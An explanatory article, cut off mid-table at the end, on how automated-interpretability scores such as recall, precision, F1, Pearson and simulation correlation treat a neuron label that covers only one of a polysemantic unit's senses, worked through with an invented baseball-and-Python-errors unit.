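# How explanation scores treat a label that covers only one of a neuron's meanings

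## Units with several senses and the labels written for them

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another do. There are too many parts for people to examine by hand, since even GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, has 307,200 neurons. Researchers therefore have a model write a short label for each part, then compute a score for how well the label fits the part's behaviour. Many parts react to several unrelated kinds of text, but the label often names only the most common kind. Whether this lowers the score depends on the scoring method and the texts used in the test.

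### Units, activations and senses

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers for each token, layer by layer. A neuron is one position in such a list. Its activation for a token is the number at that position, and the neuron "fires" when that number is well above zero. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use the broader word "unit" for any part of a network that can have its own meaning and gives a single number per input. They say a label should let a person approximate that number by picking out the inputs that make the unit fire and leaving out the rest.

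*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a neuron that would be easy to label because it is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when a researcher alters it. Many real neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire strongly on two or more concepts with no visible connection. The survey's definition also requires that changing the activation affect what the model does with each concept. Most label scores don't test this causal requirement and depend only on which inputs make the unit fire.

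A unit's senses are the coherent kinds of input that make it fire, and its dominant sense is the one that accounts for the largest share of its activating inputs. The boundary between senses is partly a matter of judgement. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) separate "faceted" neurons, such as one for knives, forks and spoons, from polysemantic ones, such as one for dice and poetry. They acknowledge that this distinction is subjective because there is no formal test for shared meaning.

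Counts of senses are soft for the same reason. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, inspected 128 neurons of an image classifier by hand and judged 31% of them polysemantic. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, had language models break down the behaviour of neurons in three language models, and ended up with averages between 2.2 and 5.5 groups per neuron, depending on the model and the layer. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) sorts the activating texts of every unit into five groups, come what may, and then measures how much the five descriptions differ. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked "possibly monosemantic" got descriptions as far apart as quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles. (Those could all turn up in one sentence, so it is a less clean case than dice and poetry.)

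### Why one unit has several senses

The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than a layer has neurons. Some features then have to share a neuron, which causes little confusion when they seldom occur together. For example, few passages contain both a baseball game and a Python error message, so a neuron that responds to both rarely has to represent both at once, and the other active neurons can show which one is present.

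Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In the summary of its 2023 work on neuron labels, OpenAI raises another possibility, that a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for. Such a neuron would look polysemantic to anyone reading its activating texts, and a short label for it would be just as hard to write.

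Researchers use sparse autoencoders to undo the sharing. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with two halves. The encoder $E$ takes the list of activations $h$ from one place in the language model and turns it into a much longer list $z$. The decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Training in the standard version minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1, \qquad z = E(h).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries of $z$, weighted by $\lambda$, which makes training drive most entries to zero for any one token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders with 131,000 entries, of which on average 30 to 66 were non-zero at a time, depending on the layer.

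Each entry of $z$ gives one number per token, so it is also a unit. Researchers call it a feature and hope that it has only one sense. Features come closer to this than neurons do, but *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* notes that many feature descriptions still mix several concepts. A label can therefore be incomplete for a feature as well as for a neuron.

In the simplest model of a unit with two senses, the unit fires on a text exactly when the text has sense A or sense B. A one-sense label gives only A, when the correct label is "A or B". Mu and Andreas describe such neurons as detecting "unrelated disjunctions of concepts", where a disjunction is a statement joined by "or". Liu and colleagues generalise this model by treating the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of $K$ groups, each with its own concept, where $K$ may be 1.

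This crude model ignores activation strength and texts that have sense A but don't make the unit fire. It also ignores whether A and B are related, so it treats a unit that fires on forks and knives and is labeled "forks" the same as a unit that fires on dice and poetry and is labeled "dice". That hardly matters for a score that only counts hits and misses. It may matter when a language model is the judge, since a lenient judge might accept a knife as close enough to a fork but wouldn't accept a sonnet as close enough to dice.

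### How a unit gets its label

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL and then test the labels. Later work follows this pattern. The most widely used version for sparse-autoencoder features is a three-step method by Paulo and colleagues. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne call Delphi, the software library that implements this method, the current standard.

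1. The researchers run the language model over 10 million tokens of text, in pieces of 256 tokens, and record where each unit fires and how strongly.
2. For each unit, a second language model, the explainer, reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens on which the unit fired. Brackets mark the tokens responsible, and their activation strengths stand after each excerpt. The explainer writes a label of a phrase or a sentence.
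3. A third model, the scorer, gets the label and a fresh set of excerpts without the activations. In the basic test it has to say which excerpts make the unit fire, and the score reflects how often it is right.

Bills and colleagues gave the scorer the harder task of predicting an activation strength for every token. A scorer that does this is called a simulator.

In both cases the label is used to predict when the unit activates. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, says it views a label as a classifier, which should have high recall (it covers most of the activating text) and high precision (it covers little else). Writing the labels costs about $200 per million features in Paulo and colleagues' set-up. At that price people label whole autoencoders at once, and the automatic score will probably be the only check on most labels.

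### Two habits that produce one-sense labels

The loop allows a label to cover several senses, but common practice pushes labels toward one. Many pipelines show the explainer only the texts on which the unit fires most strongly. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units and their labels, offers an explainer that uses the top activating tokens and texts and, according to the site, "forces concise explanations". *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, gives the explainer at most five top-activating samples and asks for one short sentence with "no hedging".

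A unit's top examples show the sense that activates it most strongly, which may not be its most common sense. If they all show the same sense, the explainer has no evidence that another exists. A small sample can also miss a sense even when the texts are chosen at random. If a sense accounts for a fifth of a unit's activating texts, a random sample of five will miss it about one time in three, and a sample of 40 will almost never miss it.

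Paulo and colleagues draw their 40 excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths, and they show how the label changes when they use only the top ones. For one feature, the label written from top examples described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or shields one thing from another. The label written from the wider sample also included "buff, buffs, or Buffy", the last a television character. The first is a real one-sense label, but the senses share a spelling, and someone could argue that the feature simply tracks the letters "buff".

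Paulo and colleagues also show why people stick to top examples. For another feature, the top examples led to a clear label about food, leftovers and meals, while the wider sample led to a muddled one about words that come before or after prepositions and articles. Weak activations are often noisy, and an explainer that has to account for all of them may miss a pattern it would have found in the strongest activations.

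The wording of the prompt also matters. Paulo and colleagues' prompt includes the instruction "Do not make lists of possible interpretations" and then asks for a concise interpretation. The instruction is probably meant to prevent guesswork, where a model offers several rival explanations so that one of them will fit. But the correct label for a unit with two senses is a list. An explainer that follows the instruction literally must either pick one sense or look for a phrase broad enough to cover both. Liu and colleagues see the second option as the problem, arguing that methods that enforce a single description produce vague generalisations.

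The instruction discourages lists but doesn't always prevent them. The same pipeline produced the label "buff, buffs, or Buffy". Other prompts have similar rules, such as one for an explainer on Neuronpedia that requires 3 to 20 words and a pattern instead of a list of tokens. In one Neuronpedia entry, the published text includes the model's working notes, so the choice of label is visible. Six of the ten top tokens are forms of "menu". The other four are "ár" twice, "TAR" and "et", and the two cases of "ár" come first in the list. The notes include the remark that variations of "menu" dominate, and the label that follows is "menu and served". Ten examples are too few to tell whether the four other tokens belong to a second sense or are noise, but the label doesn't show that the question exists.

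It is hard to say how often labels leave out a sense. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 Delphi labels by hand and rejected 19, seven of them as too narrow or too broad. They did not count missing senses separately.

### A unit for baseball and Python errors

The scores can be compared on equal terms using an invented unit. In a collection of 1,000,000 passages, the unit fires on 1,000, of which 800 are about baseball, its dominant sense, and 200 contain error messages from the programming language Python. No passage belongs to both groups, and the collection has no other passages of either kind. The unit fires rarely, but not unusually so. Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their text, and this one fires on exactly 0.1% of the passages.

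There are three candidate labels for the unit. "Baseball" covers only one of its senses, while "baseball or Python error messages" covers them all. "Sport or computing" is vague, since it is true of 5,000 passages, including all 1,000 that make the unit fire.

| Label | Passages it fits | Of these, the unit fires on | Firing passages it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "baseball" | 800 | 800 | 200 |
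| "baseball or Python error messages" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| "sport or computing" | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

A score that ranks these labels correctly must put the complete one first, because it matches the unit's behaviour on all million passages. Which label should come second depends on what the reader wants. Someone who wants no false alarms will prefer "baseball", while someone trying to find out why the unit keeps firing on program logs will get more help from "sport or computing". Which scores rank the complete label first, and under what conditions does "baseball" get a perfect score?

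## Recall and precision of a label, and which metrics notice a missing sense

If a unit either fires or doesn't, each text falls into one of four groups for a given label. A true positive (TP) fits the label and makes the unit fire. A false positive (FP) fits the label but doesn't make the unit fire. A false negative (FN) makes the unit fire but doesn't fit the label, and a true negative (TN) does neither. Leaving a sense out of a correct label turns some true positives into false negatives and changes nothing else. Whether this lowers a score depends on how the score combines the four counts.

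### Two kinds of error

The two basic ratios are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

Recall is the share of the unit's activating texts that fit the label. Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the unit. "Baseball" has 800 true positives, 200 false negatives and no false positives, so its recall is 0.8 and its precision is 1. Any label that correctly describes just one of a unit's senses will show this pattern of high precision and incomplete recall. "Sport or computing" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, because the unit does not activate on 4,000 of the 5,000 passages that fit the label.

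Real labels often have both low precision and low recall. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for texts on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Such errors may not all be missing senses, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, and weak activations are often noise.

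*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) has examples closer to the two pure cases. One unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and a label covering every "stop" had good recall but poor precision. Another unit's label, a set of token patterns instead of a sentence, had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it was nearly always right when it predicted firing but missed 44% of the firing.

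### Papers that use the words the other way round

These definitions treat the unit's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. Someone looking for a neuron that detects French text would instead take the French texts as the truth and the neuron as the detector. This swaps false positives with false negatives, and precision with recall, as Oikarinen and colleagues explain. Seen that way, the running unit detects baseball with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.8.

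*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses "precision" and "recall" in this second way, so it gives low precision with high recall as a possible sign of a polysemantic neuron. That rule doesn't carry over to label scores, where a missing sense lowers recall instead of precision.

Other names for recall and precision can also be confusing. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), which deals with image models, calls recall "Activation Coverage" and precision "Detection Accuracy", which is unrelated to the detection score for language-model labels. "Sensitivity" is normally a synonym for recall, but Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use it for how reliably a feature fires on new texts that resemble its activating examples, a quantity close to precision. They had a language model write the new texts from the examples,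 without a label. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of their new texts.

### The running example in numbers

Several metrics fold both kinds of error into one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. IoU, short for intersection over union, divides the texts on which label and unit agree that something is there by all the texts on which either does:

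$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

F1 equals 2·IoU/(1+IoU), so the two always put labels in the same order. Plain accuracy is the share of all texts on which the label's prediction is right. Balanced accuracy works out that share separately for activating and non-activating texts and takes the average:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

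The Pearson correlation in the table treats firing and fitting as 1 and their absence as 0.

| Metric | "baseball" | "baseball or Python error messages" | "sport or computing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| F1 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.333 |
| IoU | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.894 | 1 | 0.446 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.9998 | 1 | 0.996 |

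Used alone, precision gives a perfect score to "baseball" and recall gives one to "sport or computing". The other five metrics rank the complete label first, but plain accuracy does so by a very small margin and is nearly useless for a unit this rare. The unit is inactive on 999,000 of the million passages, so a label that fitted no passage would have a plain accuracy of 0.999 and score higher than "sport or computing".

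Balanced accuracy ranks the vague label above the one-sense label, and Pearson reverses the order, because the two metrics divide the errors by different quantities. Balanced accuracy divides the one-sense label's 200 missed passages by the 1,000 on which the unit fires, but it divides the vague label's 4,000 false positives by the 999,000 on which the unit is silent, so the false positives barely lower the score. A label with full recall would need 199,800 false positives before its balanced accuracy fell to the 0.9 that "baseball" gets. Such a label would be true of a fifth of the passages in the collection, and would be of little use even to someone who cared mostly about coverage.

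Pearson depends on precision, where the same 4,000 errors count against the 5,000 passages that fit the label. For yes-or-no data it is

$$r = \frac{TN \cdot TP - FN \cdot FP}{\sqrt{(TN+FN)(TN+FP)(TP+FN)(TP+FP)}}.$$

Divide the top and the bottom by TN. The top becomes TP − FN·FP/TN, and the first two brackets under the root become 1 + FN/TN and 1 + FP/TN. When silent texts vastly outnumber all the others, every term with TN underneath it goes to zero, which leaves

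$$r \approx \frac{TP}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)}} = \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}.$$

Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves this limit and also gives the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Ecologists had noticed the limit earlier, when they wanted to measure how often two meadow flowers occur together without the result changing if someone added sites in swamps and cities. For the running unit, the rule gives 0.8944 for "baseball" and 0.4472 for "sport or computing", while the exact values are 0.8943 and 0.4463.

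If a one-sense label has full precision, its Pearson correlation is about the square root of its recall, which is higher than the recall itself. This holds for on-off units on test sets where firing is rare. The result changes if activation strengths vary or if a large share of the test texts activate the unit.

### The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which metrics can distinguish a correct label from one that is too narrow or too broad. They write a unit's activations on all test inputs as a list of numbers, $a_k$, and the presence of the label's concept on the same inputs as a second list, $c_t$. A score is a function of the two lists. They fitted 19 existing methods into this scheme and compared 18 metrics.

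Their opening example is a neuron that fires on pets, with six test images showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, while "animal" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. IoU is 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 1 only for "pet". They treat polysemantic units the same way. If a neuron fires on any of several concepts and the label captures only one, they class the label as "too specific", so "baseball" for the running unit is the same kind of error as "dog" for the pets neuron.

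Both tests start from the correct list $c_t$ and damage it:

- The Missing Labels Test changes each 1 in the list to 0 with probability one half, so the label loses about half of the inputs it fitted.
- The Extra Labels Test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the label fits about twice as many inputs as before.

Oikarinen and colleagues rescale each metric to run from 0 to 1, then check whether the damage lowers each unit's score by more than 0.001. A metric passes if its score falls by that much on more than 90% of units in both tests, for real units as well as idealised ones. They simulated the idealised units, which fire exactly when their concept is present, at five frequencies, from about half of all inputs down to 0.01%.

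The real units came from eight settings. Two used the output neurons of image classifiers, which correspond to known classes of object or scene, and two used hidden neurons of such classifiers. Two used detectors for 112 bird attributes, such as wing colour, and two used the output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens. None used hidden neurons of language models or sparse-autoencoder features, the units that most automatic labels describe.

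Some of the 18 metrics need a definition:

- AUC is the chance that a random activating input has a higher concept value than a random non-activating one, with ties counting half.
- AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for the concept value moves.
- The "inverse" metrics swap the roles of unit and label.
- Cosine similarity is the Pearson correlation without the step that subtracts the averages, and Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of ranks.
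- Mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it.
- WPMI, weighted pointwise mutual information, compares how well the concept fits the active inputs with how common it is overall.

The table gives the percentage of units on which each score fell. "Top-and-random" means that half of the test inputs came from the unit's strongest activations.

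| Metric | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, ideal units | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, ideal units | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | yes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | yes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | yes |
| Recall | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | no |
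| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 100 | 53.7 | 60 | no |
| AUC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60 | no |
| WPMI | 95.9 | 100 | 58.8 | 100 | no |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2 | 100 | 95.6 | 89.5 | no |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 | no |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0 | 100 | 59.8 | 19.7 | no |
| Precision | 45.7 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 | no |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2 | 60 | 99.5 | 100 | no |
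| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 60 | 100 | 100 | no |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 60 | 99.3 | 100 | no |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1 | 67.2 | 49.2 | 44.1 | no |
| Plain accuracy | 23.8 | 60 | 70.4 | 69.7 | no |

Recall, balanced accuracy and AUC are still useful for detecting a missing sense. They nearly always fall when labels are missing, and fail only because they tolerate labels that are too broad. Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC and mean activation difference have the opposite weakness, and can score a one-sense label as highly as the complete one. Some generated-text scores rely on inverse AUC or mean activation difference. The top-and-random version of Pearson fails mainly on extra labels, but it is also unreliable when labels are missing. In that case it fell on only 69% of units for GPT-2 small and 75% for GPT-2 XL.

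Precision's 45.7% is close to the 50% expected by chance, so it doesn't indicate partial success. Deleting labels at random removes correct and incorrect ones in the same proportion on average, so precision rises or falls only by chance.

F1 and IoU pass on average, but for the output neurons of a scene classifier, each fell on only 57% of units. Pearson, which used the full activations, fell on 99% of the same units. The cut-off for counting an input as active probably explains the difference. The denominator of F1 is the number of active inputs plus the number that fit the label. If the cut-off leaves very few active inputs, halving the label roughly halves both the numerator and the denominator, and F1 behaves almost like precision.

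Oikarinen and colleagues ran a second experiment on units with known meanings. They scored every unit against every candidate label with each metric, then used AUPRC to measure how consistently correct pairs scored above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Pearson had the best average, 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867, AUPRC at 0.841, F1 and IoU at 0.814, balanced accuracy at 0.798, and recall at 0.672. Recall's result depended heavily on the other candidate labels. For one image classifier, it was 0.999 when all units and labels stood for single classes, and 0.083 when broader classes were added.

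Cosine similarity has a flaw that the two tests don't detect. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons, its result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while no other metric changed. Pearson is therefore the safer choice.

Combining metrics with opposite weaknesses can also offset those weaknesses, as F1 does with recall and precision. The harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and inverse balanced accuracy passed both tests on idealised units. In the running example, "baseball" scores 0.947 on this metric and "sport or computing" scores 0.749, so the vague label no longer scores higher.

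### Why rare units cause most of the failures

Most failing metrics work well for a unit that fires on a tenth of its inputs or more. For idealised units, Oikarinen and colleagues derived how far the scores fall as a function of γ, the share of inputs on which the unit fires:

| Metric | Fall when half the labels go missing | Fall when the labels double |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0.5 |
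| F1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plain accuracy | γ/2 | γ |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.25 | γ/(2(1−γ)) |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | γ/(2(2−γ)) | 0.25 |

If the formula for the drop in score includes γ, the drop shrinks towards zero as the unit activates less often. The running unit has a γ of 0.001, so doubling the number of inputs its correct label covers would lower balanced accuracy by about 0.0005, which is below the test's threshold. The 60% that appears so often in the results table has the same cause, as these metrics passed at three of the five simulated frequencies and failed at the two lowest.

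On real units too, balanced accuracy fell less often in the Extra Labels Test when the concepts were rarer. It fell on every unit in the bird-attribute data, where each attribute is present in at least 5% of the images. It fell on only 24% of the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where a typical class covers 0.1% of the images. Sparse-autoencoder features are usually at least as rare as those classes.

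Recall doesn't penalize extra labels, and precision doesn't penalize missing ones, however rare or common the concept is. Inverse AUPRC performs poorly when a concept is present in about half of the inputs, rather than when it is rare.

The choice of metric affects which labels people end up with. *LINE* (2026) proposes labels for image neurons, then refines them using a score in line with AUC and mean activation difference. Across neurons, these two metrics correlate only weakly with Pearson correlation, and the refined labels sometimes had a lower Pearson correlation than labels from a version without refinement.

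### Deleting labels at random and losing a sense

A label that leaves out Python errors misses every Python passage but still covers every baseball passage, so the passages it misses all share one sense instead of being a random half. For an on-off unit, this doesn't affect a metric that uses only the four counts, because 200 Python false negatives give the same result as 200 random ones. It matters when one sense activates the unit more weakly than another.

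To compute recall, precision, F1 or IoU from graded activations, a researcher has to choose a cut-off above which the neuron counts as firing. Oikarinen and colleagues count a top fraction of activations, such as the strongest 5%. Suppose the running unit fires more strongly on baseball than on Python errors, and the cut-off keeps only the strongest 800 passages, all about baseball. "Baseball" then has perfect recall, precision, F1 and IoU, while the precision of the complete label drops to 0.8. Because the cut-off has removed the Python sense from the data used to score the labels, no metric computed from that data can detect that "baseball" omits it. Mean activation difference needs no cut-off, but it can rise when a label drops a weak sense, because the texts the label still covers have a higher average activation.

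An appendix to their paper checks whether random deletion is a fair substitute for deletion by meaning. For 400 output neurons representing broad ImageNet classes, they replaced the correct label with its largest subclass in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. This resembles a one-sense label that keeps the dominant sense. Pearson fell on 100% of units with either kind of deletion. Recall fell on 92.9% of units with the subclass and 96.3% with a random subset, while F1 fell on 91.8% and 97.4%. Precision fell on about 44% in both cases. They call the results "essentially identical", which is fair in terms of which metrics pass or fail, though F1 and IoU are only just above the 90% pass threshold with the subclass.

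That shows the results don't depend on the deletion being random. It doesn't show what happens when a neuron's senses are unrelated, because a subclass and the rest of its class are related by construction, like forks and knives. The experiment also didn't vary how strongly a neuron responds to the missing part. It used output neurons with known meanings, and a hidden neuron that fires strongly on dice and weakly on poetry could behave differently.

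The main tests do include hidden neurons, but nobody knows the complete label for those, so Oikarinen and colleagues took the single class, narrow or broad, with the highest IoU as the correct concept. If such a neuron has two unrelated senses, that class probably covers only one of them, and the test shows only what happens when an already incomplete label is halved.

Missing senses can also be much smaller than half. The researchers repeated the test on the ImageNet output neurons with only a quarter of the labels deleted, which is close to the fifth that "baseball" leaves out. Pearson still fell on 99.8% of units and F1 on 92.8%, but recall fell on only 75.3%, even though recall is the quantity that a missing sense lowers. This is probably because the cut-off was so strict that only about five images per unit counted as active. Randomly deleting a quarter of the labels has a 76% chance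 of hitting at least one of five images, and deleting half has a 97% chance, close to the reported 75.3% and 95.9%. With so few activating inputs, a whole sense can easily be absent from the test.

### How far the score falls

A pass in these tests means only that the score goes down. Oikarinen and colleagues write that "it is not important how much the modified labels decrease the score", which is reasonable for a sanity check. Someone reading a single label's score needs to know the size of the drop. For a rare on-off unit and a label with full precision, it follows directly from the share of firing that the label misses:

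| Share of firing missed | Recall and IoU | F1 | Pearson correlation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.707 | 0.75 |

A label can miss a sense that accounts for a twentieth of the unit's firing and still get a Pearson correlation of 0.975, which most people would take as the score of an excellent label. A lower score doesn't show what kind of error the label makes. A label that covers both baseball and Python errors, but also fits 250 passages on which the unit is silent, has an F1 of 0.889, an IoU of 0.8 and a Pearson correlation of 0.894. The label "baseball", which misses the Python errors, gets the same three scores, so only separate figures for recall and precision can distinguish the two labels.

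## Simulation correlation

The scores computed so far for "baseball" treat the unit as either on or off. Simulation correlation also takes into account how strongly the unit activates. The score comes from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still describes their procedure as the dominant framework for automated interpretability.

### How the score works

Bills and colleagues label and score a neuron in three steps.

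1. GPT-4, as the explainer, reads five excerpts of 64 tokens on which the neuron fires very strongly, together with the activations, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4, now as the simulator, reads the label and some excerpts without their activations. It predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The researchers put the tokens of all the test excerpts into one list and calculate the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

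The simulator can hedge. If it gives a 10% chance to a strength of 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2, the prediction is the average, 1.1. With $a_i$ for the true activation on token $i$, $s_i$ for the predicted one, and bars for averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}.$$

Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves $r$ unchanged, so the scale of 0 to 10 doesn't have to match the neuron's own. But $r$ is undefined if the neuron is equally active on every token in the test, such as when it never fires. This is a problem for units that rarely fire. Only about one in 200 sets of five random passages would include one that activates the baseball-and-Python unit. Bills and colleagues therefore report a second version of the score, which uses five of the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly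 along with five random ones.

Correlation is also a cheap substitute for another test, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain. In that test, called ablation scoring, the researchers run GPT-2 XL with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulator's predictions, and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move. They then do the same with the neuron fixed at its average activation:

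$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with predicted activations}}{\text{average change with the mean activation}}.$$

The ablation score is 1 if replacing the neuron's activations with the predicted ones leaves the model's output unchanged, and 0 if the predictions do no better than a constant. A sense missing from the label would lower the score according to how much the neuron affects the output on texts with that sense, which may have little to do with how strongly it fires on them. Bills and colleagues found that correlation tracked the ablation score reasonably well, and they mostly used correlation because it takes much less compute.

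### What Bills and colleagues say about neurons with several senses

The summary that OpenAI published with the paper lists "highly polysemantic" neurons among the method's limitations, because a short label may be unable to describe them. Over 1,000 neurons got labels that scored at least 0.8, which the summary takes to mean that "according to GPT-4 they account for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". Such a score doesn't show whether the label also covers meanings that activate the neuron more weakly. The summary adds that even a high-scoring label only describes a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

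Atkinson and Feucht give polysemanticity as one reason for including the strongest excerpts when they tested labels. They write that even if a neuron has no simple description, it still seems worth checking how the method would do once polysemanticity had been solved. This makes sense for testing a labelling method, but it is a poor way to find out whether a particular label is complete, because the test partly assumes that polysemanticity is no longer a problem.

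According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's labels captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's roughly 307,000 neurons. The share of variance captured is the square of the correlation, so the threshold is a score of about 0.71. A label that covers only one sense of a neuron gets almost exactly that score if the neuron is either on or off, is rarely on, and has two equally common senses. Most neurons would score low if they had several senses, but wrong labels and poor simulation would produce low scores too.

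Bills and colleagues then tried changing the unit being explained instead of the label. They looked for directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, by alternating between writing a label for a direction and adjusting its weights to raise the score. In layer 10, the directions they found averaged 0.718 on the version of the score that uses top excerpts, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This fits the idea that single neurons mix several senses, but it isn't strong evidence, because the search optimised the same score used to evaluate the directions.

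### Where the score is in use now

Researchers first used simulation on neurons and then applied it to sparse-autoencoder features, where it was the usual way to measure label quality until Paulo and colleagues introduced cheaper tests. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each, with the open model Llama 70b as the simulator, costs $3,600 if the simulator handles all the tokens in one pass and $18,700 if it goes token by token. Having the same model pick out whole excerpts that activate the feature costs an estimated $588. The one-pass method also needs probabilities that the providers of leading closed models don't release.

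Simulation costs money, but its scores agree moderately well with human judgments. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted particular texts, and found a rank correlation of 0.60 between these ratings and the simulation scores. Liu and colleagues still use simulation correlation for language-model neurons.

The score is also used for image models, where it is cheaper to compute. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) replaces GPT-4 with a model that estimates how well a text matches an image, then correlates these estimates with the neuron's activations. *DUNE* (2026) uses a version called SIM@1, in which a single concept has to predict a unit's activation across all the test images, including those that activate the unit weakly or not at all. *Beyond Top Activations* keeps the correlation but has crowd workers judge whether the concept is present.

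### When one sense is stronger than the other

Suppose the label is "baseball" and the simulator applies it without error, predicting the same positive number, $p$, for every baseball passage and zero for everything else. Suppose also that the unit fires at one fixed strength on all baseball passages and at another on all Python passages. To keep the counts simple, each passage stands for one token, and the test uses the whole collection instead of ten excerpts.

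For a rare unit nearly every entry in both lists is zero, so the averages are tiny and the Pearson correlation is almost the same as the cosine similarity:

$$r \approx \frac{\sum_i a_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}.$$

Let the label cover $n_A$ passages on which the unit fires at strength $a_A$, and miss $n_B$ passages on which it fires at strength $a_B$. Then

$$r \approx \frac{n_A\, a_A\, p}{\sqrt{n_A a_A^2 + n_B a_B^2}\;\cdot\; p\sqrt{n_A}} = \sqrt{\frac{n_A a_A^2}{n_A a_A^2 + n_B a_B^2}}.$$

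A one-sense label therefore scores about the square root of the covered sense's share of total squared activation. If both senses are equally strong, the strengths cancel and the score is about the square root of recall.

If a neuron activates at strength 10 on 800 baseball passages and at strength 4 on 200 Python passages, its squared activations add up to 80,000 for baseball and 3,200 for Python. Baseball's share of the total is 96%, and the square root of that share is 0.98. The table shows this case and two others. The last column is for the complete label, "baseball or Python error messages", when the simulator predicts the same strength for both senses.

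| Baseball | Python errors | Firing covered by "baseball" | Squared activation covered | Score of "baseball" | Score of the complete label |
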